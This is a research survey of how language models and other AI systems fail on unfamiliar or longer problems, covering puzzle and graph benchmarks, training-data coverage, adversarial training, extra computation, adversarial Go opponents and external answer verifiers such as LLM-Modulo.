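*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which are slightly older models, on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. GPT-5 Pro solved most of them reliably up to the fifth or sixth level of difficulty, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between the first and third levels on puzzles with many constraints or steps. The stronger models also collapsed, but at higher levels of difficulty.

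In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) found the same pattern in a different task, with frontier models among those tested. The models had to reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term is 1 if certain input bits are all 1, and otherwise 0. The formula outputs 1 if an odd number of its active terms are 1. A model receives the first g terms and a new set of inputs and outputs, and has to find the next term. This requires it to work out what the known terms contribute to each output and cancel it.

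Without tools, models became far less likely to find the next term as the number of known terms grew. The accuracy of smaller models collapsed after fewer terms than that of frontier models. Neither kind showed this collapse when it could write and run code.

Mistakes on earlier terms can't have caused this fall, because the model always receives those terms correctly. But the calculation gets longer with each known term, and one slip in it reverses the result. About half of the known terms are active for any given input. If a model evaluates m active terms and gets each one right with probability p, independently, the probability that it gets their combined contribution right is:

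(1 + (2p − 1)^m) / 2

At p = 0.99, this is about 93% with 15 known terms and 64% with 127, while guessing would give 50%. The collapse is therefore compatible with a correct method and a small error rate. Still, it shows that frontier models in 2026 failed at long calculations without tools, at least in this task. In the planning tests, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote long valid plans without tools.

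A problem's length seems to matter less than unfamiliar structure in the newest test. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) had models navigate 50 mazes shown as images. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, while no earlier model solved more than 4. Some solutions took more than 75 actions. Path length accounted for only 1.9% of the variation in Astra's progress and 0.3% in Opus 5.5's, compared with 11% to 21% for the earlier models.

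But 35 of the mazes contained a switch that opened a gate, and neither model solved any of those. Both treated the unfamiliar object as if it followed a familiar convention. In mazes of equal length, the switch and gate also reduced progress more for the new models than for the earlier ones. This may partly explain the low figures for path length, since a model that always gets stuck at the gate makes little progress however long the path is. Astra solved 11 of the 15 mazes without a gate but none with one, so in this case greater skill did not bring robustness to a new element.

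### Graph problems beyond existing benchmarks

The Tower of Hanoi solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk, which makes it hard to separate difficulty from length. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used graph problems whose size can grow more gradually. In its example, one-way links run from 2 to 3, 4 to 1, 3 to 6, 5 to 4 and 5 to 3, and the task is to get from 5 to 6. The first step could go to 4 or 3. One step further, 4 leads only to 1, a dead end, while 3 leads to 6. The problem's "lookahead", the number of rounds of search needed to identify the right first step, is therefore 2.

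On the hardest part of the NLGraph benchmark, o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96%, but the average lookahead there was at most about 1.8. Rameshkumar and colleagues generated new problems with lookaheads of up to 800 and between 2 and 16 possible first steps. Accuracy fell abruptly at lookaheads of about 100 to 200, and sooner when there were more first steps to choose from. The full o3 model, tested on a few problems with lookaheads of 300 and 512, solved 10% of those with two possible first steps and none of the others.

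Models were also tested on proofs in ordinary language, made by writing each link in the graphs as a rule such as "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal". They had to give only the next step of the proof, but the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at lookaheads of about 16 to 32.

These failures probably happened because the models overlooked links stated in the prompt. Output limits were not the cause, because R1 and o3-mini rarely reached them. Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's intermediate text from 20 attempts in which it had wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 had missed a link that was in the prompt and then reasoned consistently from that mistake. Models also failed on long chains with no choices to make, but they were nearly perfect when the prompt listed the links in order.

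Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that the models do not generalize beyond the complexity of their training examples. But the errors they describe look at least as much like failures to find entries in a long, shuffled list during an otherwise workable search. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) found a much gentler decline in R1 on long chains of simple equivalences, where R1's error rate rose with length but stayed below 1%.

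Many practical problems are shorter than these. In two collections of real-world graph data that Rameshkumar and colleagues examined, a lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile. In one collection of mathematical proofs, half had at least 16 lines and a quarter had at least 32. A proof's line count is only a rough equivalent of lookahead, but these figures suggest that the safe range covers a smaller share of proofs than of graph searches.

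### Models whose training is known

Zhao and colleagues, a different group at Kambhampati's university, trained small networks from scratch, as in the maze experiments, so that they would know what the training data contained. They call their system DataAlchemy. Their main network used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but had only four layers. It learned to transform strings of letters, for example by replacing each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet or moving every letter one position along the string. The training examples showed the result of each step.

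The network made no errors on the kinds of chain it had trained on. Its accuracy fell to about zero when the test combined the same transformations in a new way. It also failed on strings shorter or longer than those in training, often padding or trimming its steps to the familiar length. Format changes reduced performance most when they affected the letters or the names of the transformations. A little extra training on a new combination restored accuracy, which suggests that the network had added one more pattern without learning the general rule. As with the maze results, we can infer little from this about how often frontier models fail in the same way.

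*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used existing models and mathematics problems generated from templates. It distinguishes harder problems of a familiar kind, problems that combine skills learned separately, and problems that need a new method because the familiar one fails or works badly. Reinforcement learning on Qwen models with 7 billion weights clearly improved results on the harder problems, but it helped much less with combined skills and hardly at all when a new method was needed. Slips could explain a drop on harder problems, but not why training helped so little with new methods. The study doesn't establish the same limit for frontier models, which have since solved open mathematical problems.

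*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, November 2026) showed that a model can learn a good method and then fail to use it. Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B, another model with 7 billion weights, to read a function's code and find two inputs that would produce a given output. For example, if the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, the output 31 could come from 31, 36, 81 or 86. A solver can work out the inputs digit by digit, which Pang and Wang call derivation, or guess whole strings until one fits, which they call enumeration.

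The trained model was about 90% accurate on new functions of the kind it was trained on, and it used derivation 85% of the time. It stayed above 80% when the question asked for more answers. On three harder sets of problems, it used derivation less than half the time. Its accuracy was 6% on the hardest set, which had functions whose inputs and outputs differed in length. In most failures, the model listed candidates until it ran out of tokens.

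A simple classifier could predict the model's strategy from its internal state before the model had written any analysis of the function. Pang and Wang suggest that the model may commit to a strategy too early. When they mixed in training problems with exactly one answer, the model used derivation almost twice as often on the harder sets and became much more accurate. With three times as many single-answer problems as multiple-answer ones, however, the model used derivation most often but made more errors carrying it out.

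The study suggests that a model can fall between learning an algorithm and merely imitating one. This model had a method that worked on new functions, but its use of the method depended on how familiar the problem looked. Larger models may select the right method more reliably, but the experiment doesn't test that.

*In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect of training data. Models trained to navigate grids did much worse when the shortest route had many turns or directions, and further training on maps like these restored most of the lost accuracy.

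### When step-by-step reasoning must generalize

Some guarantees are possible when the individual steps are familiar. Let e₁ be the probability that a model gets the first step wrong, e₂ the probability that it gets the second wrong when it starts from the correct result of the first, and so on up to step T. If the final answer is wrong, some step must have been the first to go wrong, so:

P(wrong answer) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T

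At 99.9% accuracy per step, a 100-step solution is wrong at most 10% of the time, however the mistakes are correlated. That limit is close to the 9.5% error rate for independent mistakes. For 1,000 steps the limit is 100%, so it doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove a version of this for language models:

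R ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

R is the model's expected loss on the final answer, Rᵢ is its expected loss on step i, B is the largest possible loss on one token, and k is the number of tokens per step. The multiplier does not depend on the number of steps, but the sum can still grow as steps are added. Liang and colleagues also show that the extra error from having only n training examples of each step grows in proportion to √(T/n), not T, because the same network performs every step and so learns from all the examples together.

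A model can therefore solve a combination of steps it has never seen, provided it is good at each step. The proof assumes that the text written so far contains everything the next step needs. It also assumes that the training examples of each step resemble the situations in which that step arises in the full task. If they don't, the limit gains an extra term for every step and can become too loose to guarantee anything.

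Liang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on chains of operations such as reversing or duplicating a string of symbols.

| Training examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Chains of 3 steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Chains of 3 and 5 steps | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
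| Chains of 3 steps, answers only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

Writing out the steps made the model far better at chains longer than those in its training. But accuracy still fell more than it would have with a constant error rate per step. At that rate, the model trained on three-step chains would have scored about 98% on nine-step chains, but it scored 79.3%. Duplication makes strings longer, so the individual steps late in a long chain may also have been unfamiliar.

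Qwen3-4B also did well on new combinations of operations. When one operation appeared in training only as a single step, accuracy on nine-step chains was still between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. DataAlchemy's network had scored about zero on new combinations in a similar task. Qwen3-4B was far larger and had already trained on a lot of other text, and its training examples included single steps and listed the operations still to be done. Any of these differences could explain the better result. Writing out the full state after each step clearly helped, because average accuracy on seven steps fell from 85.4% to 67.6% without it.

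The theorem covers models trained on correct examples of each step. It excludes reinforcement learning, a large part of how developers train reasoning models.

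## Scale, training data and extra computation as sources of robustness

Several of these models became more robust when their training data changed, and some did better when they could write more before answering. Researchers first studied the sources of robustness in image classifiers because they could compare hundreds of models on the same distribution shift.

### Image classifiers and the accuracy line

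ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs that has long been the standard test for image classifiers. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNet-V2, by closely following the original collection process. Small differences between the two sets still lowered the classifiers' accuracy substantially.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared 219 models on the two sets. They converted each accuracy with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The results then fell almost exactly on a straight line:

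Φ⁻¹(s) = m × Φ⁻¹(a) + c

Here a is accuracy on the original test, s is accuracy on the shifted one, and m and c are constants for that shift. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models. For satellite images from later years, a similar line accounted for 98.4%.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, even simple methods fell on the same line as neural networks, including one that labels an image by finding the most similar images in the training set. Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line but not off it.

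Moving along the line can still close most of a robustness gap. Suppose m is 1 and c is −0.5:

| Original accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63.4% | 16.6 points |
| 95% | 87.4% | 7.6 points |
| 99% | 96.6% | 2.4 points |

All three models lie on the line, so their effective robustness is zero.

The relation fails for some shifts. Miller and colleagues trained models to recognize tumors in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from another hospital with different staining and equipment. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one, so ordinary accuracy was almost useless for choosing between them. The relation was also weaker for photographs with added random noise and in one version of a test on wildlife pictures.

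### Why CLIP left the line

CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021 that learned from images and their captions, was much more robust than its ordinary accuracy predicted. It differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so the cause was unclear. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested the explanations separately. The amount of data, the use of language and the training objective of matching images to captions explained little or none of the gain. Training on photographs from a different collection, YFCC, instead of ImageNet changed robustness substantially.

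The study concluded that CLIP's robustness depended mostly on the choice of training data. The leading explanation is that diverse data shows each object in more of the conditions that a shifted test might contain, which adding more images of the same kind does not do.

But diversity has several dimensions, so a developer cannot simply increase it. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) examined visual factors such as shape and pattern separately, and found that no training source always produced more robust models than another. It proposes counting how many training images show each factor, so that developers can anticipate weaknesses before training. Later training can also undo some of the benefit of diverse data. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) notes that further training on one target collection can improve accuracy there while reducing robustness elsewhere.

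### Larger models and broader data

Developers of language models usually increase model size and training data together, which makes their effects on robustness hard to separate. Comparisons within one family of models help somewhat.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested models on text split into tokens in unusual ways, with the words unchanged. On a question-answering test, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters lost 14.7% of its score, and the 14-billion version lost 10.8%. Both lost about 7 points, since the smaller model started at 47.6 and the larger at 65.3. On a mathematics test, the larger model was more robust even though both models scored between 44 and 45 with normal tokenization. Its score fell by 16.2%, compared with 21.1% for the smaller model.

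*Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) interfered with the tokens that Qwen2.5 models chose while they solved school mathematics problems. The table covers the problems each model could normally solve and shows the share it still solved under the mildest interference.

| Weights | Pre-training only | With post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 6% | 6% |
| 32 billion | 59% | 93% |
| 72 billion | 39% | 85% |

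Size improved robustness, but the largest model was not the most robust. Post-training made a big difference to the larger models. On MMLU, accuracy fell toward chance at every size. The study attributes the drop to the exam's multiple-choice format, so we can probably infer little from it about what the models knew.

Robustness can also grow more slowly than ordinary skill. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found this in models that search for documents relevant to a query. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) derives a similar pattern for a simplified transformer that learns a task from examples in its prompt. The largest adversarial change in the task that it can withstand, ρ, grows with the square root of its capacity, m:

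ρ ∝ √m

A model would therefore need four times the capacity to withstand a change twice as large. Experiments on 21 existing language models showed the same general trend, with diminishing returns in very deep networks. The exact formula depends on a simplifying assumption that real models don't satisfy.

Extra data can greatly improve a model without extending the range in which it works. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with twelve internal units to approximate x². The output of such a network is a chain of straight segments with at most twelve bends. As the number of training points rose from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the bends were better placed. Beyond the training range, the network continues its last segment while x² curves away, so the error grows without limit, however many points are added inside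 the range.

Rocha and colleagues argue that a model generalizes beyond its data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. Their experimental setup is very different from a frontier language model, which can write out a long calculation as a series of familiar steps. But the experiment shows why a large gain on familiar inputs need not carry over to inputs outside the range of the training data.

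### Training on altered examples

If developers know which changes cause trouble, they can include them in training. In the standard version, called adversarial training, they look for the permitted change that hurts the model most on each example and train the model to handle it:

minimize over f: E[ max over t in T of ℓ(f(t(X)), Y) ]

In adversarial training, developers search a set of permitted changes, none of which alters the correct answer, for ones that fool the model. This search takes a lot of computation. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, point out a more basic problem: developers must know the set of changes in advance. They cite an image classifier with about a billion weights, adversarially trained on about 5 billion examples. It reached 71% accuracy on images altered to fool it, compared with 83.9% on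 ordinary ones.

This procedure does not reward a model for coping with changes outside T. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from quantum computing. Adversarial training of an error-correcting network cut an attacking program's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2% and lowered the network's ordinary accuracy from about 96% to 94.5%. A new attacking program, trained from scratch, then found a different weakness.

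Randomly altering training images takes less computation than searching for the worst alteration, and it can help with shifts that developers didn't plan for. In Miller and colleagues' tumor test, strong random changes to the images significantly narrowed the range of accuracies at the new hospital, but a good deal of variation remained.

In *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, Wang and Zhang (2026) changed the worked solutions used to train language models but kept the questions the same. They had a larger model explain how to solve each school mathematics problem using variable names and no calculations, then trained smaller models on these explanations. Next, they used reinforcement learning to reward the smaller models for correct answers. The reward was larger if the models had been confident in their intermediate results, and the penalty was larger if they had been confident and wrong.

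Compared with ordinary worked solutions and ordinary reinforcement learning, the method raised average accuracy by 2.10 points on familiar benchmarks and 3.86 points on unfamiliar ones. The larger gain on unfamiliar benchmarks is encouraging, but most of these were also collections of school word problems. Because the method changed both the solutions and the rewards, the comparison doesn't show which of them helped on the unfamiliar benchmarks. On the familiar benchmarks, the original models averaged 87.9% when shown a few solved examples, not far below the full method's 90.7%.

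### More varied tasks in reinforcement learning

Developers can also widen training by adding new kinds of tasks. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 programs that each generate one kind of problem, such as sorting numbers or solving a Sudoku, and check the answers. Once a model solves 90% of the hardest problems a program is giving it, the program adds harder ones. This keeps most problems at a level where the model can still learn.

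Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 kinds of problem and trained four small models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Accuracy on the 50 unseen kinds improved consistently as the number of kinds used in training grew. A program can generate unlimited problems of a single kind, so a shortage of data can't explain why models trained on only one kind did worse.

Training on all 400 tasks also helped on tests from outside the collection. It raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics, programming and logic benchmarks by 3.37 points, using about 1,100 GPU hours. Continuing the model's original training, which already covered several subjects, added only 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU hours.

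The work mainly required skilled labor. The researchers tried using frontier models to write the programs, but had trouble getting unambiguous problems and reliable checks without human help. *ReSyn* (2026) has since automated much of this work. Its generated tasks led to relative gains of 14% and 27% on two sets of difficult reasoning problems, which may amount to only a few points where the starting score was low.

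Other experiments also favor variety, by smaller or less certain margins. In *Forge* (2026), training on ten kinds of optimization problem gave an average of 53.6 on unfamiliar tests, compared with 53.0 for training on three kinds with over three times as much data on each. That difference is small enough to be noise. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 artificial programming problems of four kinds. The model did better on mathematics than it did after training on 25,000 real contest problems, although neither training set covered mathematics.

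Variety doesn't always help, however. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, trained two models with 8 billion weights each on worked solutions to abstract logic problems that required deduction, finding patterns or working backward to an explanation. Accuracy on realistic tasks in ordinary language rose by up to 14.6 points, but a mixture of all three kinds of problem did slightly worse on these tasks than any one kind alone. With Qwen3-8B, deduction gave the best average, 70.1%, and the mixture gave 69.0%. This doesn't contradict Zeng and colleagues' result, because Cao and colleagues used imitation instead of reinforcement learning and only three kinds of problem.

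All these studies measured accuracy on new tasks. A model can improve on new tasks and still lose just as much accuracy when someone rewords a familiar one. The OMEGA experiments also suggest a limit, since reinforcement learning hardly helped when a problem needed a new method.

### More computation when answering

Zaremba and colleagues varied how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini used when someone was trying to mislead them. With more computation, the attempts usually succeeded less often, and in many cases almost never. The researchers had not trained the models against these attempts, so the gain did not depend on identifying them in advance. The gain was much less reliable when the rules the models had to follow were ambiguous.

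Robustness gained through extended reasoning requires extra computation for every answer. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Extended reasoning made the model more robust to distracting documents, but the model wrote about 1,500 tokens per question instead of 250.

More reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that as models reasoned for longer, accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests but fell on some tasks designed to expose problems with long reasoning. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) had models answer each question five times and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. Without distracting material, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others, but with it they were less accurate on all four.

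That comparison doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a model that has already gone wrong may write more while trying to recover. To test whether it did, researchers would need to set the amount of reasoning themselves, as Zaremba and colleagues did. The tasks also differed. In their arithmetic problems, Zaremba and colleagues told the model exactly which text to ignore. Distracting documents have no such label, and a model that reads them for longer may find more reasons to use them. Extra computation probably helps most when the model has a clear way to check its work.

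### Superhuman Go programs with lasting weaknesses

Programs for the board game Go play far better than people, so a lack of general skill can't easily explain their mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described a program that reliably beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, despite losing to human amateurs. The program had learned to bring about a type of position that KataGo misjudged. KataGo could still lose even when it searched 10 million positions per move.

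Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. The first was a change KataGo's developers had already made, adding examples of the troublesome positions to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacking program and a defending one took turns to improve. For the third, they built a new Go program around a transformer, in case KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. They then trained new opponents against each version.

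| Version | Positions searched per move | Games lost to a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with added examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs worked against the opponents they were designed for. KataGo stopped losing to the original attacking program once its training included the added examples, and after nine rounds the defending program could beat all the earlier attackers. But new opponents still found variations of the same weakness. The last attacker in the nine rounds used only 26% as much computation as the defending program.

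More search protected the defending program against some opponents but not all. One opponent won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the program searched 4,096. Others kept winning at much higher levels of search.

People who know about the weakness find the variations about equally easy to handle, but the programs trained on many examples of it and still didn't learn the general idea. An ordinary opponent would rarely produce these adversarial positions, so the results don't measure how often KataGo fails in normal play. They do show that a program can be superhuman on average and still have a simple gap in its understanding, and that training on examples of the gap may not close it. The newest network tested dates from May 2024. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, work on its blind spots continued through 2025, so current versions may be harder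 to beat.

### By-product of capability or wider coverage

One view of this evidence is that robustness is a by-product of capability. As a model gets better at a task, it relies less on superficial features, so changing them affects its performance less. The other view is that models still do well mainly on inputs like those they were trained on, and that training keeps covering a wider range of inputs.

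The accuracy line for image classifiers fits the by-product view, because models with higher standard accuracy were also reliably more accurate under many shifts. Newer language models fit it too, since they tend to lose less performance when planning problems are renamed. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost no more tasks in the planning domains it did not recognize than in those it did. The gains from extra computation also fit, since no one had trained the models on the disturbances.

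CLIP is the best evidence for the coverage view. Its robustness depended on which images it had learned from, and earlier models trained on more of the same data had stayed on the line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift. The Go programs also fit this view, since they learned to handle their training examples but not close variations. GPT-6 Astra's failures on mazes with an unfamiliar switch and gate look similar.

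The coverage view has better support where researchers controlled the training data, but most of those systems were small or specialized. The question is still open for frontier language models. The two views also overlap, because training on a wide enough range of tasks could teach a model to check its assumptions, which would help it handle many changes it had never seen.

Comparing two models with the same ordinary accuracy but different training could help to decide between the views. Suppose both score 90% on a set of problems, but one was trained on a much wider range of tasks. After training ends, researchers invent several new ways to change the problems and confirm that people find the changed versions no harder. If robustness is a by-product of capability at the task, both models should fall by similar amounts, say to 84%. If robustness comes from the coverage of the training data,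 the more widely trained model should stay near 90% on changes that resemble its extra tasks and fall to about 84% on the rest.

Outsiders could run a weaker version of this test on commercial models by keeping some altered problems private and testing each new generation on them. If losses shrink from 20 points to 5 on published kinds of change but only from 20 to 18 on equally difficult private ones, wider coverage is the better explanation. If both shrink at about the same rate, the models are probably becoming more robust in general.

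## Checking answers with an external verifier

Instead of making a model more robust, developers can put a separate program between the model and its users to stop wrong answers from getting out. Kambhampati's main practical proposal, from 2024, is a system of this kind called LLM-Modulo. Its checking programs are called critics, because they can explain what is wrong with an answer as well as reject it. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a loop:

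1. The language model proposes an answer.
2. A format critic checks that the other programs can read the answer.
3. Other critics check the answer against the rules of the task, such as a budget.
4. If every critic accepts the answer, the system returns it and stops.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, together with the problem and the rejected answer, and the model tries again.
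6. If no answer has passed after a set number of rounds, the system gives up.

The model never decides whether its own answer is correct. People help to write the rules beforehand but take no part in the loop.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) includes a scheduling problem in which three people need a one-hour meeting on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00.

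| Person | Busy |
|---|---|
| Michelle | 11:00–12:00 |
| Steven | 9:00–9:30, 11:30–12:00, 13:30–14:00, 15:30–16:00 |
| Jerry | 9:00–9:30, 10:00–11:00, 11:30–12:30, 13:00–14:30, 15:30–16:00, 16:30–17:00 |

In the first round, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini proposed 12:00 to 13:00. The critic compared this time with the three calendars and reported that Jerry was busy from 11:30 to 12:30. The controller then sent the problem back to the model with the rejected time and the criticism.

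In the second round, only 14:30 to 15:30 can pass, because all three people are free at no other hour. If the model proposes it, the critic finds no clash and the system returns it. Jerry is busy again from 13:00, so if the model instead proposes 12:30 to 13:30, the critic rejects that too and a third round begins.

### What a verifier guarantees

A verifier is sound if it accepts only answers that satisfy its rules, and complete if it accepts every answer that satisfies them. If all of LLM-Modulo's critics are sound, it can't return an answer that breaks one of their rules. But it may return no answer, because the model may never propose a good one.

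Gundawar and colleagues found that the calendar benchmark's own verifier was incomplete. Its scoring program allowed only one right answer per problem, so it marked other valid times as wrong. This kind of fault makes a verifier reject correct answers, but does not make it accept wrong ones. They rewrote the program to accept every valid time.

Even a sound and complete verifier checks only the rules it contains. In another of the benchmark's tasks, the goal was to meet as many friends as possible in a day, but the critic checked only that each planned meeting was feasible, so it would have accepted a plan to meet one friend. Similarly, the calendar critic can't detect a clash with an appointment that Jerry forgot to enter.

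### Rare good answers and false acceptances

If each of k independent proposals is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, that chance is 63% with 100 proposals and 99.3% with 500. Real proposals are less independent. If a model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the others, its average accuracy is 50%, and more attempts will not increase the share of problems it solves.

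The verifier must also pick out the correct answer. Suppose it accepts a share t of good answers and wrongly accepts a share f of bad ones. If the system keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, the probability that the accepted answer is correct is:

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table shows the results for a verifier that accepts every good answer and 2% of bad ones.

| Proposals that are correct | Chance of a correct one in 100 tries | Accepted answers that are correct |
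|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 84.7% |
| 1% | 63.4% | 33.6% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 4.8% |

In the last row, 100,000 proposals would include 100 good answers and 99,900 bad ones. The verifier would accept all 100 good answers and about 2,000 bad ones. Allowing more attempts would not help, because the system stops at the first answer the verifier accepts, after about 48 attempts on average. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct, the verifier could accept only about one bad answer in 9,000.

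Rejecting good answers does less damage than accepting bad ones. If a sound verifier rejects half of the good answers, the system needs twice as many attempts on average, but the answers it accepts are still correct.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of false acceptances in programming. They collected programs that passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran them on a much larger set of tests. Programs from weaker models were more likely to fail the larger set. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers assigned a penalty to wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero if the penalty exceeded the value of a correct program.

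Checking each step separately can greatly reduce the problem. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a verifier can turn a model with only a small chance of getting the next step right into a much more accurate system. Suppose a solution has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Only about one complete solution in 1,000 would be correct, so if the verifier in the table checked only complete solutions, about 5% of those it accepted would be correct. If the same verifier checked each step before the model continued, about 98% of accepted steps and 82% of finished solutions would be correct. This works only if the verifier can judge a step from the problem and the steps before it, and a series of correct steps can still fail to solve the problem.

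### Travel planning and scheduling

Gundawar and colleagues compared single answers from three models with up to ten rounds of LLM-Modulo on four tasks. TravelPlanner requires a full itinerary within a budget, and the other three tasks come from the Natural Plan benchmark.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
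| Trips between cities | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting friends | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

Every score rose, but at least three quarters of the TravelPlanner problems remained unsolved. On the hardest trips, which covered ten cities, GPT-4o solved 6 of 200 problems, up from none.

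These models are now old, but later work got much better results from the same generation by searching more effectively. In *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) kept a collection of candidate plans. A program scored each plan and listed its faults, and the model then combined and revised the better ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 5.6% of TravelPlanner problems with one attempt and 55.6% with up to 800 independent attempts. It solved 95.6% with the new method and the same limit of 800. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro then solved the remaining problems.

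*TriFlow* (2025) reports 91.1% on TravelPlanner's 180 validation problems, using GPT-4o with at most eight rounds of refinement. GPT-4o reached 23.9% on the same problems in LLM-Modulo. The two systems differ in several ways, but a gap this large suggests that much of the earlier failure came from how LLM-Modulo used the model and its critics.

Such methods need someone to write down what a good plan requires. In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer systems on travel requests with both stated and implied needs. For example, someone traveling with children may need facilities that the request doesn't mention. The best system, using GPT-5.6, met every requirement in 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks, and the median system did so in 6.6%. The GPT-5.6 system met the implied needs in only 46.3% of the tasks that had them, but it met each of the other types of requirement at least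 86.7% of the time.

A verifier that checked only the stated requirements would miss these failures. Qi and colleagues could detect them because they had listed the facilities that each of 13 types of traveler needs.

### Models as their own verifiers

A separate verifier would be unnecessary if models could reliably check their own answers. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether GPT-4 could do this on four kinds of problem, with 100 of each. One kind was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24.

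| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier gives criticism | Sound verifier, 15 separate tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocks World | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocks World | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Checking its own work made GPT-4 less accurate on three of the four kinds of problem. In a separate test of how well it judged answers, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery plans. Much of the benefit of external verification remained when GPT-4 answered the same question repeatedly without receiving any criticism (last column), so the benefit came largely from having many guesses and a reliable way to choose among them.

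A later study, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), contradicted the general claim that language models can't improve their plans by checking them. Self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy in Blocks World from 49.8% to 89.3% without an external verifier. A perfect verifier would have raised it to 91.5%. In Mystery Blocks World, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 37.8%.

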